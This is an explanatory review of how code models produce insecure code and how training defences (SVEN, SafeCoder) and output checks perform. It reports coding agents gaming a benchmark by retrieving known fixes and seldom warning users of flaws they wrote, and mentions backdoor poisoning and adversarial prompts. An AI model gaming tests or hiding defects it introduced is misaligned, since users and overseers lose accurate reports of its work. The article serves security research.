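# Adversarial training and output checking as defences against insecure AI-written code

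## How models come to write insecure code, and how security is measured

A code model is a large language model that writes software from a request in ordinary language. Many now work as coding agents, which also open files, run commands and test their own changes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents daily at work. It also cites a figure from Google that agents generate 75% of the company's new code. Much AI-written code does what its users asked but is still open to attack. Two defences are adversarial training, which is meant to change what the model writes, and output checking, which is meant to catch insecure code after the model has written it.

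A program can work and be insecure because "working" concerns the inputs its author had in mind, and an attacker sends other ones. The textbook case is a database lookup. Suppose a website has to fetch a user's record by name. In Python a programmer might write either of these:

```python
# joins strings: open to attack
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# parameterised: safe
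cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

A query built by joining strings and a parameterised query both find Alice when a visitor types "Alice", so tests that look up only ordinary names won't distinguish them. When the code joins strings, the visitor's text becomes part of the command, and a visitor who types a quotation mark followed by database commands may get the database to run them. A parameterised query sends the command with a placeholder and passes the name separately, as data that the database never treats as an instruction.

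The request also doesn't settle which one to write. Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, relies on this ambiguity in *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), where every test task has at least one safe and one unsafe solution and no prompt mentions security. A model learns to program by predicting code that people wrote, and people have written both forms of the query many times. Which form the model writes depends on what was common in its training data, the code around the gap, and any further training the developer added.

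Security researchers sort such flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list. The query above is an example of CWE-89, SQL injection. CWE-22 is path traversal, where a visitor reads files outside the folder meant for them, and CWE-327 is the use of broken cryptography. CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a visitor's text so that other people's browsers run it as a script, and CWE-80 is a narrower form of it. Any security score covers only the weakness classes selected for the test, and Veracode tests four.

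### Three places to intervene

Training takes place before the model writes any code for a user. A developer adjusts the model so that a parameterised query becomes the more likely output. Every later user benefits without running anything extra, but the adjustment can also make the model worse at writing code that works.

A static analyser, such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit, searches finished code for insecure patterns without running it. It would flag the plus signs that join the visitor's name to the command. It can check parts of a program that no test reaches, but it finds only the patterns its rules describe.

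A security test attacks the program while it runs. For example, it might start a website, submit a malicious string as a name, and check whether the site returns other people's records. If it does, the code is almost certainly insecure. If it doesn't, the code may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The test also requires a program that builds and someone to write the attack.

Two kinds of training are easily confused. Security fine-tuning is further training on a fixed set of examples chosen to make the code safer, such as flawed functions paired with their repaired versions. These examples are not selected because the current model gets them wrong. Adversarial training, in the strict sense, uses inputs designed to make the model fail. People may write those inputs, a program may generate them, or a second model may produce them and adapt as the first model improves. A model can benefit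 from fine-tuning and still be vulnerable to someone who searches for requests that the fine-tuning missed.

Insecure code arises in two situations. The model may make a mistake while building what a developer wants, such as a working website, or someone may be deliberately trying to obtain insecure code. An attacker can word a request so that the flaw goes unnoticed, plant bad examples where the model will read them, or poison the training data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on a particular cue. Both situations can produce the same flawed line of code, but they need different measures. An average over ordinary requests fairly summarises accidental mistakes, but not the risk from an attacker, who can keep using whichever requests make the model fail. Jha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of software built by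 instructing AI agents, call for benchmarks that cover both accidental failures and deliberate attacks, and criticise most current ones for testing models against attackers that never change.

### Counting secure programs

Code is functional if it does what the task requires, which in practice nearly always means that it passes a set of functional tests. It counts as secure if some check finds no flaw. A study's scores are only as reliable as its oracle, which is whatever it uses to decide either question, such as an analyser, a test, a human reviewer or another model.

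A security check's recall is the share of insecure programs that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, and when precision is low, people waste time reading false warnings. If 40 out of 100 programs are insecure and a scanner flags 30 programs, 24 of them correctly, its recall is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and its precision is 24 out of 30, or 80%. A study that used this scanner as its oracle would report 70 secure programs when there are 60. Low recall makes a model's code look more secure than it is. Anyone who filters code with an analyser and then grades the result with the same one will miss the flaws that got past the filter.

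A successful exploit proves that a program has a flaw, but researchers run only the exploits that someone thought to write, so the measured share of secure programs is an upper limit on the true share.

The number a user cares about is the joint rate: the share of all tasks for which the code is both functional and secure. Sun and colleagues define it over tasks *t* and the programs *y* that a model writes for them. Let pass be 1 if the program works and 0 otherwise, and let sec be 0 if the program shows weakness *v* and 1 otherwise, for each weakness class in the set *V(t)* that could plausibly arise in the task. Then

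$$\text{joint rate} = \mathbb{E}_t\,\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\text{pass}_t(y)\times\prod_{v\in V(t)}\text{sec}_t^v(y)\Big]$$

One failure anywhere makes the product zero.

Separate scores can't replace this. Suppose a share *f* of programs works and a share *s* is secure. The joint rate can't exceed the smaller of the two. In the other direction, a share 1 − *f* fails on function and a share 1 − *s* fails on security, and if no program fails on both counts these failures use up as much of the total as they can, leaving *f* + *s* − 1. So

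$$\max(0,\; f+s-1)\;\le\;\text{joint rate}\;\le\;\min(f,\;s)$$

With *f* = 50% and *s* = 60%, the joint rate could be anything from 10% to 50%. Multiplying the two gives 30%, but only if function and security are independent. There is no reason to expect that, since a program that does nothing, for example, is hard to attack. A model that learns to leave out the risky part of a task will score higher on security and lower on function, often on the same programs, and a study that reports only the security score will show an improvement.

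### Where things stood in 2026

In July 2026 Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report Inc., a research organisation, published a study of how often leading models write code that both works and is secure. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, initiated and funded the study, but its acknowledgements state that The Weather Report kept full control over benchmarks and models. Kabanov reran two existing benchmarks on two of Google's Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The harder benchmark is SusVibes, which *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced because earlier tests such as BaxBench and CWEval confined models to small, self-contained pieces of code. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent must build a feature inside a large open-source project, at a spot where people once fixed a real vulnerability.

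Checkmarx reports that 83% to 95% of the answers worked, up from 44% to 61% one model generation earlier. Only 24% to 36% both worked and were free of the targeted flaw, and 65% to 75% of the working patches reintroduced the old vulnerability.

Those figures are slightly inconsistent. If 36% of all answers from the best model were functional and secure, and at most 95% worked, then no more than 62% of its working answers could be vulnerable. The study's download page instead gives 24% to 36% as the secure share of the *working* code, which fits the 65% to 75% vulnerability rate better. The share of all answers that were both functional and secure would then be between 20% and 34%. The difference is small when nearly all the code works, but the same mistake would double the score of a model whose code works half the time.

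Lagonsin (2026) reported in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that a prompt to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on the repository tasks. Instructing the models to reason harder added nothing and halved the number of working solutions. Making the model write a threat model first (a list of what an attacker might try) raised the joint rate to between 43% and 49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, but took four to five times as much computing. In several cases that Kabanov audited, a model had written the exact defence in its planning notes and then produced code without it.

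So a lack of security knowledge is a poor explanation for much of this. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) also supports this conclusion. Across six commercial models, explicitly asking for secure code substantially raised the average share of safe programs, and an analysis naming the specific weakness to avoid raised it further in every combination of model and language. The contrast with Kabanov's 1 to 8 points suggests that the effect of a reminder depends heavily on the task.

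Scores on the same benchmark also vary widely between studies. In *Agent Security League*, Compagna (2026) tested 13 combinations of agent and model on SusVibes in the spring for Endor Labs, another security vendor. The combination best at producing working code scored 84.4% on function and 7.8% on security. The highest security score was 17.3%, well below the bottom of Kabanov's range. Newer models and differences in the set-up around them may explain some of the gap. Compagna found widespread cheating, in which agents retrieved the known fix, so how a study treats those runs could also affect its scores. Comparisons are safest within a single study.

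Veracode runs the longest series. Its test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four weakness classes. Each task is a function with a missing piece and a comment describing what belongs there, and Veracode's own scanner checks the completed function. In the summer of 2026, an average of 56% of the completed functions were secure, compared with 55% in the first edition a year before. On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. It gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, so the best score has risen by one point in about a year. Part of the six-point rise in the average may come from the change in which models were tested, since the October average covers 18 models and the summer one covered 11.

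Pass rates vary widely by weakness class. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, gives the October pass rates as 87.4% for cryptography, 83.7% for SQL injection, 18% for cross-site scripting and 12.6% for log injection, where a visitor's text reaches a log file without cleaning. According to Veracode, a model can learn to use parameterised queries as a surface habit because they are the better choice whatever the data, but cross-site scripting and log injection depend on where a piece of text came from and where it will end up, which a model can't know if it sees only one function.

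Vonk noticed that the four class figures average about 50%, well below the headline 62%, and could not explain the gap. Unequal numbers of tasks can't be the reason if the October tests kept the summer design, which has 20 tasks per class. More likely, the class figures pool all the models tested in the series, over 100 by the summer, while the headline figure covers only the newest. Either way, the best models must do much better than 18% and 12.6% on the hard classes. A model that passed every cryptography and SQL injection task but no others would score only 50% overall, so one that scores 73% on the summer design must pass at least 46% of the remaining tasks. Vonk's conclusion that the gains are almost entirely in the easy classes is therefore probably too pessimistic about the best models.

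Veracode's figures have two further limits. Veracode checks that the code compiles but not that it works, so its 62% measures only security, and the share of code that is both secure and working cannot be higher. It also tests models on isolated functions without agent tools, whereas an agent can read the rest of the project and find out where the data comes from.

Agents that read the rest of a project may write less secure code if the existing code is insecure. In November 2026 Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the code nearby. Their first experiment had 96 tasks, made from 24 web applications in four programming frameworks. The agent had to write a new application in a directory next to up to five finished ones, which it did not need for the task. The researchers checked the results with functional tests and real exploits. Compared with an agent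 working alone, insecure neighbours lowered the joint rate by 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5, 4.5 for GLM 5.3, and 3.4 on average across three agents. Secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points on average. These effects are modest, since each agent wrote 288 programs per condition and 3.4 points is about ten programs. But the direction was the same for all three agents, and neighbours whose weaknesses could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference. This suggests that agents copy particular insecure patterns rather than just becoming less careful in general.

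The second experiment used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. For each task, the researchers removed code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw, where a program may read or write memory it should not touch, and asked the agent to fill the gap. Each task had two versions. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safeguard in one version and lacked it in the other. All five agents did worse in the version without the safeguard, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

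The effect is large, but the study has limits. "Functional" meant only that the project still built, and "secure" meant only that one known crashing input no longer crashed it. There was no neutral condition, because an agent can't fill a gap in a project without the surrounding code. The 35.4 points therefore measure the difference between good and bad surrounding code, not a drop from a normal level. The researchers also chose places where similar code existed to copy. Within those limits the comparison is sound, because they checked that their edits neither removed the target flaw nor opened another route to it.

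Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not eliminate it. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style, an ordinary request, widened the C and C++ gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them against copying bugs, or giving them a general reminder about security, left gaps of 11 to 32 points. In the web experiment, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so the agents seem to have relied less on all existing code instead of distinguishing secure code from insecure code.

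Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the agents about the flawed C and C++ code they had just written. When asked whether the code contained bugs, the agents identified the target flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similarly vulnerable code in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence of their cause, but the experiment had already established the cause by other means. The agents seldom mentioned the flaw unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it in its final message to the user in 11.8% of the vulnerable cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

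## Training on flawed and repaired code: SVEN and SafeCoder

The agents that Sun and colleagues questioned could often point out the flaw they had just written, so they already had the information needed to avoid it. The first training defences relied on a similar idea. A model's training data includes both safe and unsafe ways to write a database query, so a small adjustment might be enough to make the model favour the safe one. Two methods from ETH Zurich shaped later work. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, and *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder. Both methods are security fine-tuning, not adversarial training. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) still uses SVEN's training data, and *DeepGuard* (2026) uses SVEN as a baseline.

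### Pairs from real repairs

When programmers fix a security hole, they record the change as a commit, and the project's history keeps the code from before and after it. The two versions do nearly the same job, but only one is vulnerable, so they are well suited to be a training pair.

He and Vechev started from three existing collections of commits and found many bad examples. One collection listed a commit as a path traversal fix because its message contained the words "path" and "fix", although the commit had only changed a directory name. Other commits mixed a real repair with unrelated tidying, or relied on a function that exists in only one project. After inspecting the commits by hand, they kept 803 pairs of functions in Python and C/C++, covering nine weakness classes. SQL injection has the most pairs (204) and integer overflow the fewest (43).

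The manual work seems to have helped. When He and Vechev trained on all 15,207 pairs from the same commits, the model did worse on both security and functional correctness. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), Ding, Fu and colleagues examined 50 of SVEN's vulnerable functions and judged 94% of the labels correct, compared with 25% to 60% for four widely used datasets with automatic labels.

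### The prefix and the loss

SVEN trains a small addition to the model, called a prefix, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. As a language model processes text, it computes a set of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and later tokens draw on the earlier states. The prefix is a short sequence of extra states inserted before the first token, eight of them for a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Training adjusts the numbers in these states, which don't correspond to any words. The model then continues as if it had already processed some text. The prefix adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters.

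SVEN has two prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. "Adversarial testing" in the paper's subtitle refers to the vulnerable prefix, which shows how far someone could degrade a model without obviously breaking it. A developer who wants safer code uses only the secure prefix.

Most of the text in a pair is the same in both versions. In a repair of the database query from the previous section, `cursor.execute(` stays and only the part that inserts the visitor's name changes. If training gave every token equal weight, the few that affect security would have little influence on training. He and Vechev therefore compare the two versions and mark the changed tokens. They mark only the changed characters in the repaired program but whole changed lines in the vulnerable one, since many fixes only add text and would otherwise leave nothing to mark in the old version.

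The loss is the quantity that training reduces. It has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+w_{\text{CT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}+w_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}=-\sum_{t} m_t\,\log P(x_t\mid h_{<t},c)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}=-\sum_{t} m_t\,\log\frac{P(x_t\mid h_{<t},c)}{P(x_t\mid h_{<t},c)+P(x_t\mid h_{<t},\neg c)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{t}(1-m_t)\;\text{KL}\big(P(x\mid h_{<t},c)\,\big\|\,P(x\mid h_{<t})\big)$$

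Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* of a training program, and *h<sub><t</sub>* is the hidden states of everything before it. *c* is the program's true label, "secure" or "vulnerable", and ¬*c* is the opposite label. *P*(… | *h<sub><t</sub>*, *c*) is the probability the model assigns with prefix *c*, and *P*(… | *h<sub><t</sub>*) is the probability with no prefix. The mask *m<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for a changed token and 0 for an unchanged one. The weights *w*<sub>CT</sub> and *w*<sub>KL</sub> set how much the second and third parts count.

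The first part, the language modelling loss, falls as the secure prefix makes the changed tokens in secure programs more likely, and as the vulnerable prefix does the same for vulnerable programs.

The contrastive loss trains the two prefixes to give the same token different probabilities. Suppose the next token of a repaired program has a probability of 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.2 with the vulnerable prefix. The fraction is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the loss is −log 0.75, or about 0.29. If both probabilities were 0.6, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss about 0.69. But probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 would also give 0.75, so the contrastive loss alone could be low even if the model almost never produced the token with the secure prefix. The language modelling loss prevents this by penalising low probabilities for the correct token.

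The third part is meant to preserve ordinary coding ability. At each unchanged token, it compares the model's predictions with and without the prefix using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This part of the loss is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. He and Vechev acknowledge that this is only an indirect proxy for working code, since the training never runs a program.

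Setting the weight *w*<sub>CT</sub> above 4 sharply reduced the model's ability to write working code. Raising the weight *w*<sub>KL</sub> above 1.6 protected that ability but weakened the effect on security.

### What SVEN achieved

Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev tested SVEN mainly on CodeGen, an open code model, in three sizes. Their security test had 18 short programming scenarios, two for each of the nine weakness classes in the training data. The model wrote 25 completions per scenario. The researchers removed duplicates and programs that didn't compile or parse, then ran a CodeQL query for the one weakness the scenario targeted. They repeated the whole process ten times.

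For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the share of secure programs rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. For the other two model sizes, it rose from about 60% to over 85%. The change varied by scenario. In one scenario where a program passes user input to the operating system, the secure share rose from about 8% to about 94%. In one about unchecked memory allocation, it rose from zero to just under half. In one about using memory after releasing it, the share fell by 11 percentage points.

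He and Vechev measured functional correctness with HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems with unit tests. The 2.7-billion-parameter model solved 14.0% of the problems on a single attempt without the prefix and 11.7% with it. Given 100 attempts per problem, it solved 41.6% and 41.0%. He and Vechev describe the scores as closely matching, which is fair for 100 attempts but a little generous for one, where the score fell by about a sixth. The largest CodeGen model's score fell less, from 18.6% to 16.9%, and that of a different model, InCoder, improved slightly.

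SVEN also had some effect on weaknesses missing from its training data. The share of generated code that was secure rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on four further classes, and from 49.1% to 57.3% on another thirteen. In one successful case, the model had to load untrusted data, and the safe choice was a function called `safe_load`. He and Vechev think it likely succeeded because the training data, which lacks that function, contains others whose names begin with `safe_`. If so, some of the generalisation comes from function names and not from learning how the attack works.

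### SafeCoder: security as part of ordinary training

SVEN was designed for models that complete code. By 2024 many people were using models that had gone through instruction tuning, a stage in which a model learns to respond to requests by training on examples of instructions and good answers. SafeCoder adds security examples to that stage and changes the model's weights, so it doesn't use a prefix as SVEN does.

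SafeCoder also replaces SVEN's hand inspection with an automatic pipeline, which started with 145 million GitHub commits. Keyword searches and limits on the size of a change cut these to about 150,000, of which CodeQL could analyse around 25,000. A commit counted as a fix if CodeQL found a given weakness before the change and none after it. This left 1,211 examples, which rebalancing and cleaning reduced to 465, covering 23 weakness classes and six languages. *ProSec*, which presents a later training method, treats this scarcity of usable repairs as the main limit on the approach.

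For each pair, GPT-4 wrote a short instruction describing what both versions do, leaving out anything about security. One example asks for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure answer uses 2,048 bits and the vulnerable one 1,024, and the code is otherwise identical. As in SVEN, a mask picks out the tokens that differ, about 9% of the total on average. The two security losses are

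$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sec}}=-\sum_t m^{\text{sec}}_t\log P(o^{\text{sec}}_t\mid o^{\text{sec}}_{<t},i)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vul}}=-\sum_t m^{\text{vul}}_t\log\big(1-P(o^{\text{vul}}_t\mid o^{\text{vul}}_{<t},i)\big)$$

where *i* is the instruction, *o*<sup>sec</sup> and *o*<sup>vul</sup> are the secure and vulnerable answers, and each *m* is the mask for its answer. The first loss makes the secure tokens more likely. The second, called an unlikelihood loss, makes the vulnerable ones less likely. If the model gives "1024" a probability of 0.9, that token adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds only about 0.1.

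Each training step draws an example at random from a mix of these security examples and ordinary ones. An ordinary example gets the usual loss over its whole answer, and a security example gets the sum of the two losses above. The ordinary data was 33,000 programming examples for the coding models and 18,000 real conversations with chatbots for the general-purpose models. The researchers combined SVEN's 803 pairs with 465 of their own, for a total of 1,268 security examples. They repeated examples from rare combinations of weakness and programming language until each combination had at least 20 or 40.

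SVEN preserves the model's ordinary ability with a third loss that pulls it back towards its earlier predictions, whereas SafeCoder keeps training the model on ordinary tasks. To compare the methods, Jingxuan He and colleagues trained two models on the same data as SafeCoder with an adapted version of SVEN's loss, using eight values of the weight *w*<sub>KL</sub>. With SVEN's loss, the models wrote working code less often as their code became more secure, while SafeCoder scored well on both measures.

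### What SafeCoder achieved

The main security test sampled 100 programs for each of 60 scenarios and again used CodeQL to check them. Unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, measured functionality, and the scores are for a single attempt. In each table cell, the first number is for a model with ordinary instruction tuning and the second is for the same model with SafeCoder's data and losses included.

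| Model | Secure programs (%) | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9 → 92.1 | 20.4 → 19.4 | 24.2 → 24.2 |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3 → 93.0 | 30.7 → 28.0 | 31.9 → 31.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6 → 91.2 | 36.8 → 35.9 | 37.8 → 35.1 |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9 → 90.9 | 48.3 → 46.1 | 32.0 → 37.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 59.2 → 89.2 | 13.3 → 11.8 | 19.5 → 19.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 → 89.6 | 35.2 → 33.7 | 35.3 → 35.4 |

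Security rose by 26 points on average. HumanEval scores fell for all six models, but only by 1.6 points on average. MBPP scores rose slightly, mostly because of Phi-2. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

Removing any one component lowered StarCoder-1B's security rate. The rate fell from 92.1% to 87.0% without the unlikelihood loss, to 79.9% without the masks, and to 74.1% without the 465 new examples, which left only SVEN's pairs for training. Without the new examples, Phi-2's rate was 69.2%, no better than with no security training.

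That last result suggests the gains depend on a close match between training and test. The researchers made sure the test had at least one scenario for every combination of weakness and language in their new data. On 15 separate scenarios from classes outside the training set, Mistral gained almost 10 points, but CodeLlama and Phi-2 hardly changed and StarCoder-1B lost 4. He and colleagues conclude that SafeCoder doesn't generalise strongly across weakness classes.

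Some covered scenarios got much worse. For StarCoder-1B, the share of secure code fell from 81% to 5% in a scenario about database queries in Go, and from 97% to 3% in one about hashing passwords. With only SVEN's pairs as security data, the same model scored 100% and 93%, so the newly collected examples probably caused the drop. They included only eight Go examples of SQL injection, and a misleading pattern in a few of them might have been enough. The average is still high because most other scenarios reached or came close to 100%.

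### The case for the approach

Even with these exceptions, the original results strongly support both methods. CodeQL flagged far fewer programs from the eleven trained models (five with SVEN, six with SafeCoder), and scores on general coding tests usually fell by only a point or two. The datasets were tiny for language model training. SVEN took under three hours to train on the largest models tested, and SafeCoder added little to a training stage that developers run anyway.

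After training, SVEN adds only a little computation each time the model is used, for a handful of hidden states, and SafeCoder adds none. The user doesn't need to run a scanner or know which weaknesses to worry about. Asking for secure code is simpler, but it helped models of that period only slightly. He and colleagues found that a general reminder raised the share of secure code by only 2 to 5 percentage points across four models.

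SVEN and SafeCoder both concentrate on the few tokens that determine whether code is secure, and try to leave everything else unchanged. If a model kept its general coding ability on HumanEval, it was therefore reasonable to expect that it would also still write working code on security tasks.

### What separate tests could not show

HumanEval is a weak test of whether the trained model still writes working code for security-sensitive tasks, because its problems seldom involve databases, file paths or passwords, where the training changes the model's behaviour. A model that left out the risky step in such tasks could still score normally on HumanEval, and CodeQL would pass its programs as long as they compiled. Nobody ran functional tests on the programs in the security scenarios or checked the HumanEval answers for security flaws.

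The joint rate is therefore unknown, and the bounds in the previous section don't apply because they require both scores to come from the same tasks. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) tested the same programs for both security and functionality. CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN scored 71.9% on SVEN's own security measure, but only 29.1% of its programs were both secure and functional.

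Removing duplicates also distorts SVEN's security rate. If a model writes the same insecure program 15 times and ten different secure ones, only 11 distinct programs remain, ten of them secure. The rate is then 91%, although a user would get secure code 40% of the time. The rate can also come out too low. Duplicates were common, making up more than half of the 25 completions in several scenarios.

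The evaluations also rely on CodeQL. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) reproduced the original CodeQL scores, so the numbers are not in doubt. But each query looked for only one weakness, and a program with a different flaw would pass. SafeCoder depends on CodeQL more heavily, because CodeQL was used both to select its new training examples and to grade the results, and 42 of the 60 test scenarios were adapted from examples in CodeQL's repository. Flaws that CodeQL misses therefore go uncounted, as they do when the same analyser is used for filtering and grading.

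Neither study included an attacker trying to get around the defence. He and Vechev tested SVEN on 16 small changes to one SQL injection scenario, such as misspellings and reworded comments, and its output stayed 100% secure. But those changes came from an earlier study of GitHub Copilot and were not designed to defeat SVEN. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) later tested both methods with prompts written to defeat them.

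## Two re-tests of the trained defences

The original tests of SVEN and SafeCoder did not show whether the programs that passed CodeQL also worked. Two research groups later checked this. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), at the University of Utah, ran functional tests and security scans on the same programs and compared each defence with the model it started from. Their paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, is the final version of the study that reproduced the original CodeQL scores, and it appeared at ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference. Tessa and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, ran a smaller joint test of function and security, then altered the prompts to see whether the defences held.

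Both groups added PromSec, and the Utah group also added CodeGuard+. Neither method changes the model's weights. CodeGuard+ changes how a model chooses each token to favour outputs that meet certain constraints, such as using a text-formatting function that respects a length limit. Someone has to write these constraints, and the method also adds matching advice to the prompt. PromSec scans the code the model writes with an analyser, uses a second neural network to repair what the analyser flags, and has the model turn the repaired code into a new prompt. It repeats this until the analyser finds nothing or it reaches a round limit.

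### Checking the same programs twice

Dai and colleagues needed tasks that were complicated enough to get wrong and came with functional tests. BigCodeBench, a general benchmark of 1,140 Python tasks, met both requirements. SecCodePLT, a security benchmark, lacked the tests, so the researchers had a language model propose inputs, ran the benchmark's reference solutions on them, and recorded the outputs as the correct answers. This produced an average of 7.5 tests per task, which they inspected and corrected by hand. Together, the two benchmarks have more than 2,300 tasks.

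They tested five open models, among them CodeLlama-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They also tested PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The other three methods need access to a model's weights or to its choice of tokens. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders that access.

Three static analysers checked every program: CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit. A program counted as secure only if none of them flagged it, and it counted towards the joint rate only if it also passed all its functional tests. Because a program that fails one test out of six may still be useful to a programmer, the study adds a softer score called SAFE. A flagged program scores zero, and an unflagged one that passes a share *c* of its tests scores

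$$\frac{e^{c}-1}{e-1}$$

Passing every test gives 1, and passing half of them gives about 0.38.

The analysers disagreed widely on Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench. CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. Bearer alone reported broken cryptography 200 times. Bearer and Bandit gave the base model almost the same scores as the versions with SVEN, SafeCoder and CodeGuard+, so this model had hardly any security gain to weigh against any loss of function. Unlike SafeCoder's original test, BigCodeBench was not built to match SafeCoder's training data, which may explain why the two tests gave different results.

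### How much the analysers missed

To decide which analyser to trust, Dai and colleagues read a random sample of 44 programs that Mistral had written with SVEN for the security tasks. Two language models judged them too. The published counts add up to 42 programs, 21 insecure and 21 secure.

| Check | Insecure programs found (of 21) | Secure programs wrongly flagged (of 21) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
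| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 53% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 | 50% |

CodeQL, the analyser used for the headline scores of both SVEN and SafeCoder, missed 19 of the 21 insecure programs. The sample is small and covers one model with one defence, but a true miss rate below about 70% on programs like these would be unlikely to produce this result.

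The language models made the opposite mistake, flagging secure programs as insecure. The study puts their false positive rate at nearly 50%, but that is roughly the share of false alarms among all the programs in the sample, including the insecure ones. Qwen flagged 86% of the secure programs. Llama flagged every program, secure or insecure, so it is no use as a check.

Together, the three analysers caught at most 14 of the 21 insecure programs, assuming no overlap in what they caught, and wrongly flagged at least six of the secure ones. The joint rates in this study could therefore be too high or too low. Comparing the same model with and without a defence is safer, provided the analysers make similar mistakes in both cases.

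### Joint rates against the base model

The table below gives joint rates on BigCodeBench, in per cent. The GPT figures come straight from the study. The others are estimates from the effect sizes it reports. An effect size here is the difference between two rates, divided by the typical spread of a yes-or-no result:

$$d=\frac{p_0-p_1}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}}$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the base model's joint rate and *p*<sub>1</sub> the rate with the defence. The study also gives the percentage of each base model's secure, working programs that later broke, and those percentages fit only certain whole numbers of programs, which gives *p*<sub>0</sub>. For GPT-3.5 the same arithmetic recovers the published base rate exactly and gives *d* = 0.172, where the study has 0.171.

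| Model | Base | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 27 | 23 | no clear change | no clear change | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 19 | 13 | 15 | no clear change | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 17 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32 | – | – | – | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | – | – | – | 36 (no clear change) |

The study tested 21 combinations of model and method on BigCodeBench. Fifteen differed from the base model by more than chance would easily explain, and 13 of those did worse. For most of these combinations, a user who wanted code that was both working and secure would have done better without the defence.

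The study's abstract makes a stronger claim, that many techniques degrade the base model "by more than 50%". That holds for PromSec on Qwen and DeepSeek, whose joint rates fell by about 70% and 64%. It also holds for SafeCoder on Mistral, but Mistral started at only 6%. SVEN reduced Qwen's joint rate by about 16% and DeepSeek's by about a third. The clearest exception is SafeCoder on Qwen, where the difference from the base model was less than one percentage point (p = 0.74).

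Some percentages in the study's text are also wrong. It reports that PromSec lowered GPT-3.5's joint rate by 23% and its SAFE score by 28%. In the study's table, the joint rate falls from 32.19% to 24.47%, a decline of 24%, and the SAFE score falls from 44.45% to 38.10%, a decline of 14%. SAFE may have fallen less because some of PromSec's programs failed only a few tests. The share of programs passing every test fell much further, from 50.8% to 31.7%.

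CodeGuard+ produced the only two clear improvements, on CodeLlama and Mistral. However, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose its constraints according to the flaws that the analysers had already found in the base model's code. They also found that most of the code CodeGuard+ produced with these two models had faulty indentation, which breaks a Python program, and they corrected it with a script before testing. The correction is reasonable for measuring what the method could do, but a user who ran CodeGuard+ without it would not have seen the improvement.

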